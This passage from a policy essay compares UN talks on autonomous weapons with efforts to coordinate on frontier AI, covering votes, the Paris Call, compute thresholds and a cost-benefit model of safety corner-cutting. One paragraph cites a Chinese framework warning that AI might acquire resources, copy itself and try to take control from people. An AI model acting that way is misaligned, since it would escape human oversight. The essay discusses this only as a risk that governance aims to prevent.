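The United States also launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023, and nearly sixty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They agreed to review the legality of new systems, test them, train their users and be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. Austria and Ireland endorsed it while campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons, so states that support binding rules do not necessarily see voluntary ones as competing with them. China, Russia, India and Brazil did not endorse the declaration.

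### Civilian AI divides states differently

Russia presents itself as a supporter of the UN's role in civilian AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored its draft resolution, which excluded military uses, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant reports 42.

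States that supported a treaty in the Geneva talks were divided over the draft. Mexico voted for it, while Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that it tried to influence a separate UN process before discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, raised mainly procedural objections. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. None of these objections was about how dangerous AI is, so the vote probably reflects trust in Russia and views on where to hold the talks more than views on AI safety.

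Developing countries were also concerned about access. Cuba wanted them to have a meaningful part in creating AI as well as regulating it, and Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to attend the next UN dialogue on AI governance. In Geneva, India and the African parties similarly asked that rules on weapons not cut them off from technology. Negotiators on frontier AI could offer states access if they accept limits, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty does with civilian nuclear energy. This offer would be less useful to states that already build the most advanced systems.

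### The Paris Call and its missing signatories

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. They agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating these models and to share information about serious incidents. The developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full on Government.nl, lists "loss of control" among the risks the framework should address.

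The text also lists the heads of nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Early reports, such as Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), gave six because Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone were not yet on the list. Finland, France, Norway and Sierra Leone had signed Brazil's statement on autonomous weapons, and Britain, Canada and Japan had joined the American draft. States that disagree about a weapons treaty can evidently work together on frontier AI, at least while the commitments are voluntary.

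The absences from the Paris Call matter more than the signatures. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that neither the United States nor China signed, and neither did Google or Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic signed even though their own government had not. Weapons makers could not do the same in Geneva, because only states can join the CCW. An agreement like the Paris Call lets companies start cooperating before their governments agree, but a promise from OpenAI does not limit what the Pentagon asks it to build.

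The American government has preferred to deal with AI companies directly. In September 2026, President Trump and several chief executives reached an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

China's official language on AI risk is stronger than its absence from Paris suggests. In 2024 a national standards committee warned in a safety framework that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But China has also called for a ban on autonomous weapons and then abstained on mild resolutions about them. We therefore can't tell from its warnings about AI which limits it would accept on its own companies.

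In Barbados on 23 November, two days after the weapons conference ended, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). States could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported. The next day he told the Security Council that people must keep control over decisions to kill, and again called for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons.

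### Which lessons carry over?

In Geneva, states agreed on principles years before they had to decide whether rules should be legally binding, and they still haven't decided. That sequence doesn't show that principles lead to law. States banned blinding lasers without first declaring principles, once the main objector changed its policy. Frontier AI already has several sets of principles, including the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Another set would be weak evidence that binding rules were coming.

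The weapons talks also suggest that states can agree to define a system by what it can do, as they did in September. But no new duty depends on that definition yet, and states might have fought much harder over the same words in a treaty.

Applying this lesson to frontier AI is an analogy, and an imperfect one. Engineers decide in advance whether a munition can search for its own targets, but developers often learn what a general-purpose model can do only by testing it after training. Its abilities also change when a user gives it new tools. Regulators have therefore used computing power as a substitute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A common estimate of the operations needed is

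$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model, called parameters, and $D$ is the number of pieces of text, or tokens, in its training. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just below the threshold.

A threshold based on training computation is easier to check than one based on capability, but it goes out of date. If the threshold were $10^{25}$ operations and better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, developers could train an equally capable model three years later with an eighth of that computation, and the rule would not cover it. Negotiators would have to revise the number regularly, which is difficult in a forum where any state can block a revision.

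The best-supported lesson from Geneva is how much one reluctant state can do, since Russia kept the word "negotiate" out of the November mandate. Governments could limit that power in an agreement on frontier AI by choosing another voting rule, but they would still need the United States and China, where most leading developers are. If either country refused to join, many of the most advanced systems would fall outside the agreement, even if 160 states had voted for it. A weapons treaty without the major powers would at least bind other states that can buy or build drones, but few of those states could train a frontier model.

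Diplomats have also moved more slowly than the armed forces they hoped to regulate. Several governments wanted to go slowly and would have found reasons to do so in any forum, so the diplomats didn't necessarily cause the slow pace.

Far more governments now take an interest in AI, which could make talks on frontier AI quicker than those on autonomous weapons. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations spoke about AI in the September 2026 debate, up from five in 2022. But autonomous weapons also had wide attention by 2023, and three years later no negotiations had begun.

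### Where the comparison breaks down

The table lists five differences between frontier AI and autonomous weapons. Each one makes coordination easier in some ways and harder in others.

| Frontier AI | What makes coordination easier | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| A few developers build the leading models | Fewer parties have to agree | Any one of them can undo much of the benefit by staying out |
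| The developers are mostly private companies | Governments can regulate them under national law | Companies can lobby, and may know more than their regulators |
| Training takes large numbers of specialised chips | Inspectors might monitor data centres | Efficient methods need fewer chips, and people can copy a finished model |
| No body of law is comparable to humanitarian law | Opponents can't say that such law is already enough | Negotiators have no shared rules to start from |
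| An accident may harm the state that built the system | Restraint can be in a state's own interest | The state has to believe in the danger |

For anyone who wants a binding agreement, the most useful difference between advanced AI and autonomous weapons is probably that AI training is easier to monitor. Autonomy in a drone is hard to detect, but a frontier training run needs a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity, so undeclared training is harder to hide. Inspectors would still have to establish what a known data centre was doing. Governments haven't yet tested this kind of inspection system between rivals, so the hope that it would be reliable is based on engineering and on experience with nuclear inspections.

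The lack of existing law probably makes agreement on frontier AI harder on balance. In September the weapons group reached consensus largely by restating rules that its members already accepted. Negotiators on frontier AI would first have to agree on the basic duties, such as when a developer must stop training a model. Opponents could also still object without citing humanitarian law, since the United States could argue instead that self-regulation is sufficient.

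The last difference could change what governments want. Suppose that by cutting corners on safety a state gains an advantage worth $a$ over its rival, and the rival loses as much. Cutting corners also adds a probability $q$ of an accident that would cost each of them $H$. If a state is choosing only for itself, it gains from cutting corners when

$$a > qH$$

Suppose the advantage is worth 5 and the harm from an accident is 100. If the probability of an accident is 3%, the expected harm to the state is 3, so it gains 2 by going ahead, whatever its rival does. But if both go ahead, the advantages cancel out and each faces an expected loss of 6, 3 from its own decision and 3 from its rival's. Both would do better under an agreement, though each would be tempted to cheat. If the probability is 7%, the expected harm exceeds the advantage, and each state has reason to hold back even without an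 agreement.

With autonomous weapons, most of the direct harm falls on the enemy's soldiers and on civilians near the fighting, so $q$ is small for the state that deploys them. This is one reason to expect more restraint on frontier AI. But the numbers here are invented, and real governments may estimate the risk differently. If the United States put the risk at 3% and China put it at 7%, only China would have reason to slow down. Shared evaluations and incident reports might narrow such a disagreement, so the modest measures in the Paris Call could be useful even if they aren't binding.

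### Two readings of the record

Guterres is the most prominent optimist about coordination on AI. He told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He expects two new UN bodies to help: a global dialogue that includes every country and a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence.

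His comparison with aviation leaves out how regulators got their powers. A government can ground an aircraft, and airlines accept common standards because their planes have to land in other countries. Few AI developers depend as much on foreign approval. The weapons treaty he wanted by 2026 also does not exist, which is a poor precedent for his timetable. In his favour, governments have become much more interested, and the nine that signed in Paris came from both sides of the dispute over autonomous weapons.

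The French AI safety group CeSIA is more sceptical of what governments and companies have agreed so far. According to Stanciuc, it said the Paris Call lacks teeth. The wording supports that criticism. Developers undertake to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories set no deadline and no common limit on risk. The record in Geneva also supports it, because negotiators there had a standing treaty, an established body of law and twelve years, but still could not commit to binding rules.

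The argument that coordination on frontier AI must go worse because it has none of these advantages is also an analogy. It is open to question because Russia, the state that blocked negotiations in November, has none of the leading frontier developers, so the United States and China could reach an agreement on frontier models without it. Their shared position on nuclear decisions in 2024 is evidence that they can agree on a narrow principle when both see the danger, but neither offered inspections, so it doesn't show that they would accept them.

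The United States' change of course is stronger evidence for the sceptics. Within two years it went from supporting UN talks on military AI and endorsing the Seoul blueprint to opposing the talks and declining to endorse the blueprint's successor. The Geneva rules did not cause this change, so a better forum would not have prevented it. A future American government could reverse course again, and an agreement that needed the United States would have to survive such changes.

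Guterres's deadline for a framework on AI risks is November 2027, a year before the expert group on autonomous weapons has to report. Governments that meet his deadline will therefore have to agree on frontier AI before they know whether their longest-running talks on military AI have produced anything binding.
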